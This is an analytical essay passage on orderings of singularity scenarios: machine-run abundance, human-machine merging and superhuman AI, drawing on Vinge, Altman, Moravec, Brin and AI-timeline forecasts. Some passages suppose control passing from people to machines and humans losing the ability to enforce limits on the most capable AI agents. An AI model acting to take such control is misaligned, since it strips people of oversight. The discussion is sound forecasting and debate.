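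The disagreement about what people can foresee is harder to resolve. Vinge's 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* compares people imagining events after the singularity to a flatworm imagining opera. If people can foresee so little, nobody can promise that everyone will have housing, medical care and a monthly payment.

The more detailed such a promise is, the less likely it is to come true in full. Suppose a forecaster claims that machines will produce plenty, their owners will share it, money will still exist, people will still own land, and governments will still pay pensions. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Kurzweil's forecasts are detailed in this way. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter that shares its title with Amodei's essay, describes one that combines an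 end to want with a merger in 2045 that multiplies human intelligence a billionfold. The chapter also notes that Kurzweil graded his own past predictions as 86% accurate, while some independent estimates are much lower.

A modest promise of abundance is compatible with a modest limit on what we can predict. In 1998 Vinge still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but the claim he called "very credible" was only that progress would be harder to understand than before. Someone can accept this claim and still think that nobody would go hungry if the machines served people.

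A forecaster may also be able to describe the possible outcomes without knowing which will happen. Transpolitica retells the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's example of a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which valley it falls into. Nobody can predict where the rock will fall, but anyone on the ridge can see both valleys. David Wood's definition of the singularity makes its outcome practically impossible to predict, yet in *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) contrasts "sustainable superabundance for all" with a disaster he calls Catastrophic General Intelligence. These positions are consistent as long as he thinks minds like ours can picture the outcomes.

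### Machines surpass people, then offer merging

In one possible order of the scenarios, machines first surpass people, then provide plenty for them, and finally offer to merge with anyone who wants to.

At first, developers have control, along with any government able to stop them. Once machines run production, control passes to whoever the machines obey, or to the machines themselves. By the time people can merge with machines, they can do so only on terms that someone else sets.

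Abundance would remove most of the economic pressure to merge with machines, because nobody would need to merge to earn a living. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, argues that if AI does every job better alone, people may not lose much by staying unplugged. The jobs that require a human might even require an unplugged one. A chess match between two merged players, for example, would just be two AIs playing each other, and nobody would see the point. People might still want to merge to live longer or understand the world better.

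Better understanding could in principle give people back some control, because they could judge proposals that had been far beyond them. But, as with updates to a merged mind, they would be judging the machines partly with components the machines had supplied. This would be less of a problem if independent systems provided the enhancement, or if some people had become more capable before the machines took over.

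### People merge first and drive the acceleration

In the reverse order, people with brain-computer interfaces become better at research and use that ability to design better interfaces. At first, device makers, regulators and early users share control. Control then moves to the enhanced researchers, who design each upgrade and understand it better than the regulators do. After enough upgrades, most of the thinking may happen in the machine parts, and control depends on who maintains them.

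People who hadn't merged would have reason to worry well before that, because those who had might displace them even if machines had not displaced humanity. In *DAVID BRIN's speculations about the future*, Brin calls the risks from technologically augmented people and organisations less understood than those from intelligent machines, but "more immediately pressing".

This order would probably be slow, which is its advantage. Regulators could study each implant before allowing the next, and everyone else could see what merging did to people. Nearly three years passed between Neuralink's first operation and its permission to start a pivotal trial. If every generation of implant took three years to test, ten generations would take 30 years, whereas ten generations of AI models, at about three months of training each, would take two and a half years.

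The slowness of this order also makes it unlikely to happen without help, because separate AI would overtake the merged researchers unless somebody held it back. A rule like the one OpenAI proposed in November 2026, limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, could let machines become more capable only as people did. But lawmakers would have to decide which people to measure. If they measured the most capable merged people, everyone else would fall behind both those people and the machines.

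### Plenty without an explosion

Automation could also make goods cheap without any machine becoming superhuman. Companies would decide which work to automate, governments would tax the proceeds, and people would still direct research. The people competing for control would be owners, voters and officials, although they could still gradually come to depend on systems they no longer understood.

Vinge described one way progress might stay this gentle. Writing as if from 2050 to explain why no singularity had come, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. He did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness. Under this rule, if computers doubled in power every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount every two years. Such steady improvement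 could still automate many farms and warehouses in fifty years.

Vinge's 2007 talk also includes an optimistic future of this kind. He thought that when people have hope, information and communication, they quickly start to act more wisely than their elites. This optimism is about people and doesn't depend on machines that are both superhuman and kind.

In its early years, machine-run abundance would look much like the future in which machines surpass people. Vinge suggested two symptoms of an approaching singularity: persistent unemployment because technology has replaced workers instead of moving them to other industries, and an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organisations. Unemployment is a poor guide because ordinary automation could also cause it. The research symptom is more useful because an intelligence explosion requires research, whereas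 a country can automate its warehouses and still be short of scientists.

### How Altman, Moravec and Brin combine them

Altman's essay contains all three scenarios: a takeoff that is already under way, robots that build more robots, and a slow merge with machines. He imagines that companies make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that these robots then run the whole supply chain, from mining minerals to building chip factories. He gives no growth rate, but if the number of robots doubled every year, after 13 years there would be about one for every person alive today.

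The merge is supposed to be gradual, but the technology for a close merge arrives late. Altman lists "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" among the discoveries that faster research might bring by 2035. In 2017 he presented merging as a way to avoid a conflict between people and machines, but his 2025 safety plan doesn't rely on it. Under that plan, developers would first solve the alignment problem, so that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

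Zvi objects that these goals conflict. An AI that acts on what everyone collectively wants will sometimes have to refuse what its user wants. Altman also wants users to have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on", but he leaves those bounds to a future conversation. That would be reasonable if people were sure to still have authority by then, but Zvi doubts that they could enforce a social contract once AI systems were the most capable agents. He thinks a very rich world would probably choose to treat its poorer members well, though nothing would force the elite to do so.

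Moravec divides the scenarios by place. People on Earth live on pensions from taxed robot companies, as in his version of machine-run abundance. Vinge sums up the rest of Moravec's scenario as a slow takeoff in which "old-style humans get the earth", with ruthless competition everywhere else. In *Robot* (1999), people may turn themselves into machines if they leave Earth. Their descendants and those of the robots become minds that nobody on Earth could understand.

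Voters keep control in this arrangement only while the border keeps superhuman minds out. Vinge saw a risk that "second and third rate superhumans" would be stuck where humans live. A mind that had lost the competition in space could still be far more capable than anyone on Earth. Keeping it out would require guardians of similar ability, and the pensioners would then depend on them.

Brin sorts futures by how they turn out. In 1998 he listed three: some form of singularity, self-destruction, and a retreat to a more traditional society. Vinge remarked that his own kind of singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post introducing Brin as a guest writer, lists four options because it separates a positive singularity from a negative one.

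Merging and machine-run abundance can each be positive or negative in Brin's division. His condition for a positive singularity is that ordinary people take part voluntarily. A society where everyone was rich but had to accept an implant would fail this condition, and so might one where machines offered merging only after taking over everything else. His other two options allow for the possibility that no singularity of any kind happens.

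### What the forecasts imply about the order

People could merge with machines first only if the technology for it arrived before machines that surpass them, so the order of the scenarios depends partly on when each technology arrives. Four groups publish well-known forecasts for advanced AI, each using its own definition of the term.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, combines answers from about 1,800 people on one question about general AI and about 1,900 on another. The Metaculus figures used here are from July 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The AI Futures Project uses a model of how fast AI improves at long tasks.

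For brain emulation, Sandberg built a model in 2014 from his own guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists in 2025.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that converses convincingly, does well on language and maths tests, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
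| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a long, tough Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
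| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Kurzweil | People merging with AI | 2045 |
| Sandberg | Emulation of a human brain, if it ever comes | 2059 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Emulation of a human brain | 2125 |

All of these forecasts except Kurzweil's are median estimates, so they leave a substantial chance of much earlier or much later dates. Such estimates are also fragile. The two AI Impacts questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The researchers' date for machines that do every task was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

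The AI Futures Project's method gives much earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR found that a leading model of spring 2026 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Reaching tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours would require seven more doublings, which at that rate would end in the second half of 2028. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and finishing half of such year-long tasks is not the same as surpassing people at everything.

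If the Metaculus forecast is roughly right, integration will not come first. Implants are still experimental, although Musk's date of 2027 for a fast link is close, and Merge Labs expects its work to take decades. Even if the number of electrodes doubled every year, it would not match the number of nerve fibres connecting the brain's halves until about 2044.

The institute's forecast leaves more time before AGI. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. If a powerful interface arrived in 2045, Kurzweil's date, it would probably come before AGI. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

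Combining one person's date for merging with another's date for AI is also misleading. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines by 2045 partly because he expects human-level AI in 2029. If computing power doubles every year, as he assumes, it would grow about 65,000-fold in the 16 years between, and separate machines would benefit long before people could join them. Altman's interface likewise depends on AI speeding up research. If AI takes until 2050, better interfaces will probably take longer too, because researchers will have to develop them without that help.

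On present evidence, merging looks more likely to follow superhuman AI than to precede it, if merging means a link that makes people superhuman. Forecasts for interfaces are too few, and too often come from people who sell or hope for them, to justify a precise probability. A long international slowdown could reverse the order if it held back separate AI but let interface research continue. But a 20-year slowdown starting in 2028 would end before the median date in Sandberg's model and long before the one the neuroscientists gave, so people who merged first would probably need implants.
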